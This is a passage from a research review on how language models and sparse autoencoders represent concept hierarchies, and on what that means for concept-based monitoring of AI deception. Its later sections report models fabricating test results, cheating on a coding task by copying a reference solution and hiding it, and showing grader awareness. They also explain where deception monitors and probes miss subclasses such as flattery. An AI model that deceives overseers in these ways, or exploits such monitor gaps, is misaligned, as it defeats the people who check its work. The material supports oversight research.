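*C²R* (2026), a newer method, leaves the features unlinked and adds a penalty to the loss that encourages them to behave consistently across samples. The penalty acts on the activations, whereas the earlier method OrtSAE constrains the decoder directions, and combining the two improves the results further. The penalty has two components, and removing either one severely damages the reconstruction or makes the features merge separate concepts.

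Grandien and colleagues suggest relaxing sparsity, because a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy could be more useful than a sparser one without it. In the bird example, this would mean accepting the extra 50 activations so that the bird feature fires on penguins. Relaxing sparsity may also make features less precise. In the spelling experiments, SAEs with many active features per token had first-letter features that missed fewer words but also fired on more words that began with other letters.

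## Whether language models pass properties down and respect exceptions

A bird feature may fail to activate on penguins because of a fault in the sparse autoencoder, so this failure is weak evidence of how the model will answer questions about penguins. Researchers have to test the model itself. They have examined whether it applies a parent class's properties to its subclasses, whether it withholds a default from an exception, and whether a change at one point in the hierarchy affects the concepts that depend on it.

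Many of the tests use invented words, so that the model has to work from what the prompt tells it. If a test asked whether penguins have feathers, the model could answer correctly because it had read that fact many times, without inferring it from penguins being birds.

### Wugs and daxes

In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) tested 22 language models. They began with pairs of sentences, such as "a robin can fly" and "a penguin can fly", and counted a model as correct if it gave "can fly" a higher probability after "robin" than after "penguin". They then introduced an invented subclass, pairing "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" with "A wug is a penguin. Therefore, a wug can fly."

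On sentences about animals, the models averaged 67.1% on the plain pairs and 68.9% on the wug pairs. Guessing would give 50%. These scores are consistent with property inheritance, but inheritance can't explain all the correct answers on the wug pairs, because the models also got 41.3% of those pairs right when they had got the matching plain pair wrong. A model that rates penguins as more likely to fly than robins has no correct fact to pass down to the wug.

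Misra and colleagues then gave the models a second, distracting sentence. The models were given that a wug is a robin and a dax is a penguin, and the researchers compared the probabilities that the wug and the dax can fly. Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the penguin sentence came first and to 47.2% when it came just before the conclusion. Large models that process text from left to right did worst in the second case. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, scored 26 points below chance, so it usually assigned the property to the most recently mentioned animal. A program that follows links from wug to robin would give the same answer in either order.

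### "Birds fly" after a penguin

Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024), in *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, studied how seven medium-sized open models handle exceptions. They asked each model whether a statement like "birds fly" was true. If the model said yes, they mentioned that penguins don't fly and asked again. People generally still accept "birds fly" after hearing this, because they don't take it to mean that every bird flies.

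All seven models agreed significantly less often after the exception. Four of them never agreed with any of the abstract statements, such as "birds have property P". Leidinger and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as in line with human reasoning about exceptions. But they also write that a classical reasoner would reject "birds fly" on learning about penguins, and the models behaved much more like that reasoner. The abstract statements are a harsh test, though, because someone who knows only that eagles lack property P has some reason to doubt that birds have it.

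Agreement also fell after the control examples, both supporting ("owls fly") and irrelevant ("lions have manes"). After irrelevant examples, agreement with everyday statements dropped below 50% in four of the models but stayed above 85% in one, OpenHermes. The exception therefore probably didn't cause all of the drop after the penguin sentence. Repeating the question may have led the models to change their first answer as if it were a mistake.

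Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns from the default logic literature, including the penguin case and the Nixon diamond. In one question, the model reads that birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds and Tweety is a penguin, and must say whether it can reasonably infer that Tweety doesn't fly. On 15 uncontroversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 96% and the best version of GPT-4 about 94%. The models responded in much the same way when nonsense words replaced the real ones, so they were not just recalling facts.

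These scores are less impressive than they look, because "yes" is the right answer for 12 of the 15 patterns. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%, roughly what Phi-2 and two of the Llama 2 models scored. The Nixon diamond is a better test because the right answer is "no". The Claude models scored above 80% on it, but one version of GPT-4 scored below chance. The headline scores also leave out the two patterns with longer taxonomies.

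Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether conclusions followed *deductively*. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" make it reasonable to infer that Chuck is cute, but they don't prove it. On this simple pattern, the models averaged 80.5% on questions about reasonable inference and 25% on questions about deductive inference. Many answered as if there were no difference between the two, or as if "cats are cute" meant "all cats are cute". Prompting the models to reason step by step lowered the scores of the better ones by 11 points on average, and some of the written reasoning treated an exception as a refutation of the general statement.

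### Exceptions in newer models

The most recent evidence comes from *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026), which generates conversations that reveal a hierarchy one fact at a time. For example, a model might read that zibbers are a kind of tarn, tarns are a kind of kitylu, and kitylus float. It should conclude that zibbers float. If it then reads that tarns don't float, it should withdraw that conclusion. If it next reads that zibbers are an exception among tarns and do float, it should conclude again that they float. A fact about some other kind of kitylu shouldn't change its answer about zibbers. The test therefore covers inheritance, exceptions and changes to a parent, all within the prompt.

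Sadhu and colleagues compute the correct answers with a method adapted from Horty, Thomason and Touretzky, in which the more specific class overrides the more general one. Each class in their taxonomies has a single parent, so most of the disputes about conflicting paths don't arise. A separate set of conversations uses chains of defaults about objects, such as "red objects are generally cubic" followed by "cubic objects generally do not roll". Some of these also include claims from sources of different reliability. The possible answers are yes, no and unknown. These are some of the scores on the harder conversations, for models answering without a reasoning mode:

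| Model | Chains of defaults | Unbranched taxonomy | Branching taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 79.1% | 74.6% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.1% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.3% | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 31.4% | 53.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 43.8% | 39.7% |

Models did much better when they could reason before answering. When a new fact in a hard branching taxonomy should have made no difference, Qwen3-32B was right 68% of the time without its reasoning mode and 94% with it. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons first, almost always withdrew a conclusion about a taxonomy when a new fact defeated it.

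GPT-5-mini did badly on chains of defaults, however. After answering yes and then being given a fact that defeated the conclusion, it changed its answer correctly only 20% of the time, even though it correctly labelled 95% of those facts as weakening the conclusion. GPT-5.1 changed its answer correctly in 3.5% of such cases. When Sadhu and colleagues asked about the effect of a new fact before asking for the conclusion, most of the models they retested became less likely to give up a conclusion.

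In five of the nine models, confidence in the right answer also fell with distance in the hierarchy, by up to seven percentage points for each link between the new fact and the conclusion. In a symbolic program, transitivity makes a conclusion equally certain whether it is one link away or six.

In short conversations about taxonomies, GPT-5.1 scored above 90% even without reasoning first. Current models can therefore usually follow an explicit hierarchy and its exceptions when the hierarchy is small or they can reason before answering. Models still had trouble with longer chains of defaults in the summer of 2026, but stronger ones have come out since and may do better.

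### Taxonomy or similarity

Tests that use an explicit hierarchy of invented words measure how a model reasons from a prompt, but not how it uses what it learned about real birds in training. A model could pass a property from birds to robins because it represents robins as birds, or only because it represents the two as similar. Psychologists have asked the same question about people. In 1998 Steven Sloman found that people were more willing to extend a new property from birds to robins than from birds to penguins, although they agreed that both robins and penguins were birds.

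Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters pass properties down from a category to its members. A typical prompt was, "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" They used about 2,000 pairs of concepts in which the second belonged to the first, and as many in which it didn't. Half of the non-members were the concepts most similar to the category, and half were the least similar.

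Non-members of a category can be more similar to it than some members are. On a measure based on human judgments, penguin has a similarity of 0.82 to bird, but bee has 0.92 and gazelle 0.87. A model that relied on similarity alone would extend a property of birds, such as being "daxable", to bees before penguins.

The models' answers mostly followed category membership. They were right for 79% to 90% of the pairs, depending on the model and the similarity measure. On average they leaned towards yes for members, even dissimilar ones, and, with one exception, towards no for non-members, even similar ones. But within each group they leaned further towards yes when similarity was higher. The probability of yes correlated with the human-based similarity measure at 0.59 to 0.68. This correlation overstates the role of similarity, because members are usually more similar to their category than non-members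 are. The comparison within each group is better evidence.

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of the activations that encodes the membership relation. Their method resembles the swaps in the MIOE benchmark. If the base question is about birds and robins and the source question is about birds and orchids, copying the right subspace from source to base should change the answer to the base question from yes to no. When the researchers chose pairs using the human-based similarity measure, copying the best subspaces produced the expected answer in 80% to 85% of cases, but in only 63% to 67% on a harder set of atypical members and similar non-members. With the other measure, which compares how words are used, the drop was only about five points.

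The researchers had trained those subspaces on a balanced mixture of pairs. They also trained some on easy pairs alone, where every member was similar to its category and every non-member was dissimilar. These did well on new easy pairs but much worse on the hard ones. A researcher who looks for "bird" using only robins and chairs may therefore find a representation of being bird-like rather than of being a bird. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the representations the models use. The experiments do not show that the models have separate mechanisms for the two.

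### Turning a Labrador into a cat

Another way to test inheritance is to move a subject to a new category and check whether its properties change to match. Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen (2024), in *TAXI*, made 976 such changes to 164 familiar subjects. If a Labrador becomes a cat, for example, it should start to meow but still have four legs. They made the changes in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with three methods. Fine-tuning trains the model briefly on the new category, and ROME makes a targeted change to its weights. The third leaves the weights unchanged and tells the model in the prompt to imagine that a Labrador was a kind of cat.

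| | No change | Fine-tuning | ROME | Prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | – |
| Gives properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Gives properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |

After fine-tuning, the model nearly always said that the Labrador was a cat, but it did no better than chance (roughly 25%) on the properties that should have changed. It had learned to state the new category without inferring what followed from it. The prompt worked better, but the model still scored far below the 19 people who answered the same kind of questions, so the failures were not only a side effect of editing the weights. A current model would probably do much better with the prompt, which simply asks it to imagine that the Labrador is a cat.

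Rare subjects such as the Pekingese took on their new category's properties slightly more often than common ones such as the Labrador, possibly because the model had fewer stored facts about them to compete with the change. A Pekingese has all the ordinary properties of a dog, so the difference is not one of typicality, as it would be between a penguin and a more ordinary bird.

### Reading the parent from the child

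TAXI tested the model's answers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata and colleagues, looks for the link itself in a model's intermediate layers. Linear Hierarchical Encoding finds a direction for each parent concept as follows:

1. Record the activations for a child, such as "Tokyo", at one layer and for its parent, "Japan", at a later layer.
2. Approximate how the model gets from the first to the second with a linear map, parent ≈ *W* · child + *b*. The researchers estimate *W* by averaging, over eight examples, how small changes to the child's activations affect the parent's.
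3. Run an approximate inverse of the map on the parent's activations, average the results over its children, and scale the average to length 1.

The result, *v*(Japan), is a direction that the activations of places in Japan should share. To decode a child's parent, the researchers choose the parent whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activations. To steer the model, they change the activations *h* at every layer. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they compute

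*h* ← *h* + β‖*h*‖ (*v*(Germany) − *v*(France))

where β sets the strength. The change succeeds if the model now gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

Sakata and colleagues tried this on places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They estimated the maps on some branches of each tree and tested them on others. For places, they used Europe, the Americas and Oceania for the estimates, and Asia and Africa for the test. They also kept only the links that the model got right in a multiple-choice question. These are the averages over the five domains:

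| Model | Correct parent decoded | Steering succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.35 |

Several controls support the results. On Llama 3.1 8B, a standard linear classifier reached only 0.55 for decoding and 0.35 for steering, and changes of the same size in random directions almost never worked. When the researchers shuffled the parent labels in the test, decoding fell below 0.01, so the method was not just distinguishing countries from cities. However, steering had side effects when they applied a change meant for one pair of parents to a child of a third parent. The model then wrongly answered about a fifth of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

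The gap between decoding and steering was widest for organisms in Qwen3 14B, where the researchers could decode the parent 76% of the time but steer it only 12% of the time. They interpret such gaps as the difference between what activations encode and what the model uses. But steering worked better when Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice format with plain sentences such as "a panther is a". Average success rose from 56% to 80% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 47% to 72% on Qwen3 8B. On organisms in Qwen3 14B, even a crude method that averages the children's activations improved from 15% to 54%. The 12% rate therefore doesn't show that Qwen3 14B makes little use of the relation, because the list of options in the prompt may have given the model another way to reach the answer.

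The directions also depend on the domain. A map estimated on one domain could often decode parents in another but seldom steer them. The models therefore don't seem to have one general is-a mechanism that works equally well across domains, although the arrangement of concepts is similar from one domain to the next.

### Dolphins among the fish

One decoding error involved the dolphin, an atypical mammal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method correctly put the dolphin under Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but at the next level it chose fish instead of mammal. Dolphins and whales resemble fish in shape and habitat, so one would expect this mistake if the grouping reflected similarity. A symbolic network with correct links from dolphin to Cetacea and from Cetacea to mammal could not make it.

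The model may not have classified dolphins as fish, because the researchers had removed links that it got wrong. The error may instead come from their method, which uses a separate map for each level, so nothing forces the decoded parents to form a consistent path. The method also placed the Chinese city of Leping in India and then, correctly, in Eastern Asia. The dolphin is a single case chosen as an illustration, and the researchers don't report how often the method decodes atypical animals incorrectly.

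### Changes that skip a generation

Sakata and colleagues also tested whether a change to a direct parent reaches the higher ancestors. If they steer Tokyo's parent from Japan to France, the model should also place Tokyo in Western Europe and Europe. If they steer the parent to China, the region and continent should stay the same.

Sometimes this worked completely. After a change of Tiberias's parent from Israel to Morocco, the model preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. The table gives the success rates on Llama 3.1 8B when the new parent was in a different branch, so that every ancestor should have changed:

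| Domain | Parent | Grandparent | Great-grandparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 30% | 56% | 63% |
| People | 4% | 71% | – |
| Organizations | 17% | 78% | – |
| Organisms | 84% | 98% | – |
| Research topics | 0% | 13% | 17% |

In every domain, the higher ancestors changed more often than the parent the researchers were trying to change. For people, the grandparent changed in 71% of cases and the parent in 4%, so the grandparent changed without the parent in at least 67% of cases. For example, a model might start to classify a tennis player as a kind of scientist while still classifying them as a tennis player.

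In a symbolic network, the change would pass through the parent, so Tokyo would be in Europe because it is in France and France is in Europe. The pattern in the table can't come from this kind of inference. More likely, the direction from one parent to another contains both broad and narrow differences, and the broad ones have more effect. This would fit Nava and Wyart's finding that, in vectors learned from word co-occurrence, broad splits between concepts are larger than narrow ones. Sakata and colleagues say that their results don't establish step-by-step propagation through the ancestors.

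When the region and continent were supposed to stay the same, they did for 85% of places. Much of this is because the changes often had no effect. In 86% of the failed attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, across all five domains, the model's top answer was the same before and after the change.

### Broken rules or graded similarity

Symbolic networks fail because of their structure, regardless of what their nodes represent. Adding the missing link or replacing the badly chosen rule corrects every affected case at once.

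Most of the models' failures look different from those of symbolic ontologies. Models are more likely to fail when a member is unlike the rest of its category, and their failures also depend on the number of links, the order of the sentences and the wording of the question. Changing a parent shifts the probabilities of its ancestors, but the effect does not pass through the parent. One would expect these failures if membership were a matter of degree, although the sensitivity to wording and order needs further explanation.

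Graded similarity can't fully explain the results, because the models in the daxable experiment mostly respected membership even when similarity favored the opposite answer. Invented words are stronger evidence. A zibber has no familiar properties that could make it resemble a tarn, so GPT-5-mini must be using the links in the prompt when it withdraws the conclusion that zibbers float. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that in people, taxonomy may determine whether a property passes down, while similarity affects how strongly it does. This also describes their models fairly well.

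Language models that treat "birds fly" as "all birds fly" make the same mistake that led symbolic AI researchers to develop default logic.

The evidence about stored knowledge is weaker than the evidence about prompts because it comes mostly from small models, and the experiments change which category something belongs to rather than the category's properties. A more direct test would edit a model's weights to add the fact that birds have a particular hormone, then ask about robins, penguins and bees without mentioning birds. A model that used a taxonomy would attribute the hormone equally to robins and penguins, while one that used similarity might attribute it to bees more readily than to penguins.

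## Where oversight depends on a concept hierarchy

A model that passes properties down imperfectly may still answer most questions about birds. Concept-based oversight needs more than that, because the overseer checks or changes one general concept and assumes that the result holds for the specific concepts below it. Four uses depend on this assumption in different ways:

| Use | What the overseer infers | What breaks the inference |
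|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a parent | If a child is active, the parent is active | The parent stays silent on a child |
| Auditing a branch | If a concept isn't in the branch, the model doesn't have it | The concept has no feature, or its feature is elsewhere in the graph |
| Steering or removing a parent | A change to the parent affects every child | The parent's content is also in the child features |
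| Correcting a concept bottleneck model | If a child is present, so is its parent | The child's label doesn't match what the network learned |

### A monitor for deception

The simplest monitor raises an alarm whenever a parent feature fires. The following example is invented. A company wants to detect deception by its chatbot and uses an SAE feature labelled "deception". Its staff count three kinds of behaviour as deception: fabrication (making up facts), omission (leaving out something the user needs to know) and flattery (insincere praise). They test the feature on 1,000 deceptive replies:

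| Kind of deception | Replies in the test | Replies on which the parent fires | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| Omission | 250 | 240 | 96% |
| Flattery | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| All | 1,000 | 928 | 93% |

The monitor misses nearly all flattery, but its average still looks good because flattery makes up only 5% of the test. Even perfect recall on flattery would raise the average by less than five percentage points.

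Now suppose the company puts the chatbot in an app where people ask for opinions on their poems and business plans. Of every 1,000 deceptive replies, 600 are now flattery, 200 are fabrication and 200 are omission. The monitor's recall for each kind is the same as in the test, so it catches 24 + 196 + 192 = 412 replies, or 41%.

Absorption by a separate flattery feature could cause this. The flattery feature and its parent would then fail the 0.9 rule, as with the penguin and bird features, so a co-activation graph would omit the one child that the monitor misses.

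The clearest evidence that a parent feature can fail to fire in this way comes from the spelling experiments, where the main feature for S did not fire on "short". Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a concept that matters to safety, looking for SAE features that detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. No single feature could separate the harmful requests from the harmless ones, even in the training data, but combinations of about 20 features could. This doesn't prove absorption, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. Even so, a single "harmful intent" feature chosen as the parent would have been a poor monitor.

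The company could monitor every child concept separately, but this causes more false alarms, which is a good reason to want a parent concept that works. If 200 monitors each wrongly flag 1% of harmless transcripts, and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 87% of harmless transcripts.

### Text about deception

A parent feature that fires on all its children can still be the wrong feature to monitor. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it fires, so a "deception" feature may be named for passages about con artists and lying witnesses. It would then fire when an honest model summarises a fraud trial, but might not fire when a model reports the results of a test it never ran, because that report reads like any other.

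A feature for text about deception is different from a feature for deceiving, just as an article about penguins is different from a penguin. It also isn't a parent of features for particular ways of deceiving. Putting these features in one branch mixes up different relations, much as an is-a link from egg to chicken does.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a deceptive reply with no obvious signs of deception in its wording. An early version of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version "wins decisively" in test runs, although the model had no way to run code. A feature that responded only to deception as a topic would probably not have fired on this reply. Anthropic examined it with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a model's activations at one token into a short description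 in words. One description called the passage a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

Such descriptions are not proof either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Mythos 5 warns that NLAs can hallucinate, and that a description alone shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The same caution applies to SAE features.

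In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) distinguish what activates a feature from how the feature affects the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, many features in early layers matched words the model was reading, while many in late layters matched words it was about to write. When they removed a feature whose direction pointed to a coherent group of output words, the score of the feature's top word changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing a comparable feature without such a group changed the same score by only 0.02 to 0.13. An overseer could use this kind of test to check whether a "deception" feature affects the next word. Checking whether it contributes to deceiving someone would require testing the model's behaviour over a whole reply.

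### Searching a branch for dangerous concepts

An overseer uses a monitor to look for something they already have in mind, while an auditor may want to find out which concepts a model has. To do this, the auditor opens a branch of the hierarchy, such as the one for pathogens, and reads the labels. If a particular pathogen isn't there, the auditor may wrongly conclude that the model has no concept of it.

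In database design, the closed-world assumption is that anything the database doesn't list is false. This is safe for an airline timetable because the airline has undertaken to list every flight, but there is no guarantee that an SAE's dictionary includes every concept the model uses.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much an SAE can miss by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about three in a million. The SAEs had room for all 3,200 features and explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four SAE types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent.

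If an SAE recovers only the most common 8% of these features, it misses any that appear in fewer than about one sample in 35. The best type, TopK, recovered 43%. If those were also the most common features, it would miss any that appear in fewer than about one sample in 1,100. A general concept is usually more frequent than its children, so an SAE could find the parent and miss a rare child even without absorption. The percentages won't carry over to real models, whose features are neither random nor independent. But the bias towards frequent features is a problem for audits, since the concepts an auditor worries about are often rare in ordinary text.

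Anthropic had a failure of this kind while training a version of Claude Mythos 5. Its researchers looked for "grader awareness", meaning that the model represents that something will grade its work. They found it with NLAs and confirmed it with simple probes, but could not measure it with SAEs. They suspect that the SAEs lacked the relevant features or that their procedure for interpreting features was inadequate, probably because the concept is complex and made up of several others. An auditor who had only the SAE features could have concluded that the model had no grader awareness.

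Readable labels don't make a branch trustworthy. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while keeping some parts at or near random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An auditor could therefore read a plausible list of concepts that has little to do with how the network divides things up.

### Removing a parent

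Removing a parent is attractive because one change might deal with every child, including children nobody has thought of. To switch off an SAE feature, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activations *h*:

*h* ← *h* − *z* · *d*

Here *z* is the feature's strength on that input and *d* is its direction. If the feature is inactive, *z* is zero and nothing changes. The company in the invented example could switch off its deception feature and leave 96% of the flattering replies unchanged.

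Removing the direction itself would work better in that case. If *d* has length 1, the change is

*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *d*) *d*

Suppose the activations for flattery are *b* + *p*, where *b* is the deception direction and *p* is a perpendicular component specific to flattery. If the SAE's flattery feature has absorbed *b*, switching off the deception feature leaves *b* + *p*, but removing the direction *b* leaves only *p*. Removing *b* works even when the deception feature doesn't fire, as long as all the child concepts share one direction for deception.

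The evidence on removing dangerous knowledge is discouraging for SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work in which Farrell and colleagues tried to remove a model's knowledge of bioweapons by fixing related features at chosen values. This method was less effective than methods without SAEs, but the result doesn't show that missed child concepts were the reason. Sakata and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence that changes don't follow the hierarchy, since a change aimed at a parent concept often altered the grandparent and left the parent unchanged.

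A change can also affect too much. A model needs some concept of deception to warn a user about a phishing email, so removing the concept entirely could make the model less safe.

Anthropic's work on grader awareness used steering more carefully. Its researchers compared the activations for a prompt about an assistant writing code with those for similar prompts that also mentioned grading or exploiting a grader. They used the differences to suppress grader awareness at every layer. They then measured three habits separately, and all three became less frequent: presenting minor decisions as judgment calls, "virtue signaling" about the model's own conduct, and announcing that it was following instructions. Anthropic considers these effects mostly superficial and saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies. Because the researchers measured each habit, they didn't have to assume that changing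 the general concept would affect it.

### Correcting a concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model has human concepts built into it. It first estimates whether each named concept is present in an input, such as a picture, and then computes its answer from those estimates. A person who notices a wrong estimate can correct it, and the model recomputes the answer.

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, add a hierarchy to this design. In their kitchen pictures, for example, fruit is above apple, and apple is above red apple. People label only the top level, and the method finds the lower levels with a hierarchical SAE. Each concept has two lists of numbers, *c*⁺ for when it is present and *c*⁻ for when it is absent. The model mixes them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present:

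*c* = *p* · *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) · *c*⁻

Information about apples is part of *c*⁺ for fruit. Suppose the model gives fruit a probability of only 0.1, and a person points out an apple in the picture. The correction changes *c*⁺, but *c*⁺ has a weight of only 0.1 in the answer. The model therefore also needs to apply the membership implication from apple to fruit by raising the probability of fruit to 1. Hill and colleagues allow for this update.

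The rule is sound if the child concept matches its label. But suppose the concept labelled "apple" also responds to some pears. A person who correctly marks "apple" as absent from a picture of a pear then makes the model worse, because the model loses information it was using to recognise the pear.

Something like this may have happened in the experiments. Hill and colleagues simulated a person's corrections by matching the discovered concepts to known labels. On the kitchen pictures, the discovered ingredients scored 0.80 and their varieties 0.79 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting discovered concepts often improved the model's answers, but some corrections had no effect and others lowered accuracy, particularly on the kitchen pictures. They suspect that inaccurate or biased labels caused these failures. Corrections to the top-level concepts, which people had labelled,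 worked as well as in an earlier model with a shallower hierarchy. This supports their explanation, since the correction method was the same and the main difference was where the labels came from.

### Probes that need no hierarchy

An overseer who wants to detect deception could avoid most of these problems by collecting examples of it and training a probe on the model's raw activations, which requires neither an SAE nor a tree of features. This is a serious objection to using extracted hierarchies for monitoring, and most direct comparisons support it.

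Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 classification tasks, including whether a headline came from a front page and whether one sentence implied another. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then chose again with SAE probes added to the candidates. They selected an SAE probe on 14 tasks, but average performance on new data fell slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than a plain linear probe. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

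Also in 2025, Smith and colleagues built a deliberately difficult test of harmful intent. They added jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, and kept some kinds out of the training data. They also turned harmful requests into harmless ones, for instance by asking the model only to repeat the text in capital letters. A linear probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more than 99.9% of the time. It had therefore learned to distinguish harmful text from a harmful request, a distinction similar to that between text about deception and deceiving. Probes that used about 20 SAE features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

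Newer SAEs have not reversed this. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents a training method that substantially improves SAE probes on unfamiliar data, but probes on raw activations still do better. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also reports better results with raw activations when computing time is not a constraint. Its best results came from adding a prompt about the task before reading the activations. An SAE feature is usually a worse detector than a probe on raw activations for a concept that an overseer can name and illustrate with plenty of examples.

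### Subclasses that a probe misses

A probe for deception still has to detect fabrication, omission and flattery. The invented table could also describe a probe whose training data contained little flattery. Removing the SAE avoids absorption, but the overseer still infers from good average performance that the detector works on each subclass.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem hidden stratification. A classifier does well on a class as a whole but badly on a subclass that nobody labelled. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described it in medical imaging in 2020. One of their examples is a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Many X-rays that show a collapsed lung also show a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. The classifier did well on patients with a drain and much worse on those without, who are the most likely to need a diagnosis. Across several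 kinds of medical image, they found relative differences in performance of more than 20% on clinically important subclasses.

Language models can have a similar problem. The subspaces that Rodriguez and colleagues trained on typical members of a category worked much worse on atypical ones. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts because a network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

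Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions, with A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and C at (0.7, 0.7). A probe has to detect C, and each training input contains just one concept. The rule "the two numbers add up to more than 1.2" works on every training input, because C adds up to 1.4 and the others to 1. But an input that contains both A and B is at (1, 1), which adds up to 2, so the probe reports C when it is absent. No other linear rule would get all four cases right, because C lies inside the triangle formed by the other three points. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* therefore recommends improving sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs, instead of abandoning it for linear probes.

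These failures are possible but not inevitable. Smith and colleagues' probe handled jailbreaks that were not in its training data, perhaps because that data included several kinds of jailbreak and some harmless requests that looked harmful. An overseer can't tell from the average whether a probe fails on a particular subclass, and so needs results for each one.

A hierarchy is useful here as a list of subclasses to test. People can write such a list themselves, as the company did when it divided deception into three kinds. SAE features may help them find subclasses or shortcuts they hadn't thought of. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless data contained questions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. They corrected the data before training the linear probe,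 so the SAE contributed to the probe's good result. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems without an SAE, by looking at the texts on which an ordinary probe fired most strongly.

### What laboratories do now

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both used models' internal activations for oversight. Anthropic has described its methods in more detail, and they changed during the year. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with SAE features and other interpretability tools to investigate the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods for Claude Mythos Preview, lists individual SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass". Researchers used gradients to estimate which features causally affected the model's behaviour.

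In June, Anthropic monitored Claude Mythos 5 mainly with probes for concerns it had chosen in advance, including dishonesty, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) and awareness of being evaluated. It ran these probes on every transcript during most of the model's later training. Claude grouped and filtered the transcripts with the highest probe scores, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. An AI investigator then used NLAs to look for differences between the model's activations and its stated reasoning.

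OpenAI also uses classifiers on activations. *Path to Astra* reports that the company added them to detect cyber abuse when it released GPT-5.6. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes broader monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users run the model with tools.

Little of this oversight relies on inheritance through an extracted hierarchy. Anthropic trains separate probes for separate concerns. To check its findings on grader awareness, it used prompts that ranged from general to specific: writing code in a training episode, being graded on correctness, being graded on style, being graded on style by a language model, and exploiting that grader. These could form a small hierarchy, but Anthropic measured the direction for each prompt separately. The September card lists fabrication and the suppression of an important caveat as separate groups of findings. Claude formed these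 groups after examining the transcripts.

Separate probes can also catch behavior that would not fall under the probe's concept in any sensible hierarchy. For example, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 cheated on a coding task by copying from a reference solution and then kept quiet about it.

Oversight still depends partly on parent concepts. An overseer who relies on a probe for "dishonesty" assumes that it works for every kind of dishonest behaviour. The order of the steps also matters. In September, Anthropic applied its NLAs to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged. In that setup, an NLA might be able to describe a flattering reply as insincere, but only if the monitoring flags the reply first.

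## Checks from ontology engineering that could be applied to neural hierarchies

An overseer who wants to rely on a parent feature instead of training a separate probe for every concern needs a reason to trust each link below that feature. Ontology engineers have the same problem with hand-built hierarchies, and researchers could adapt several of their checks to neural features.

### A record for each link

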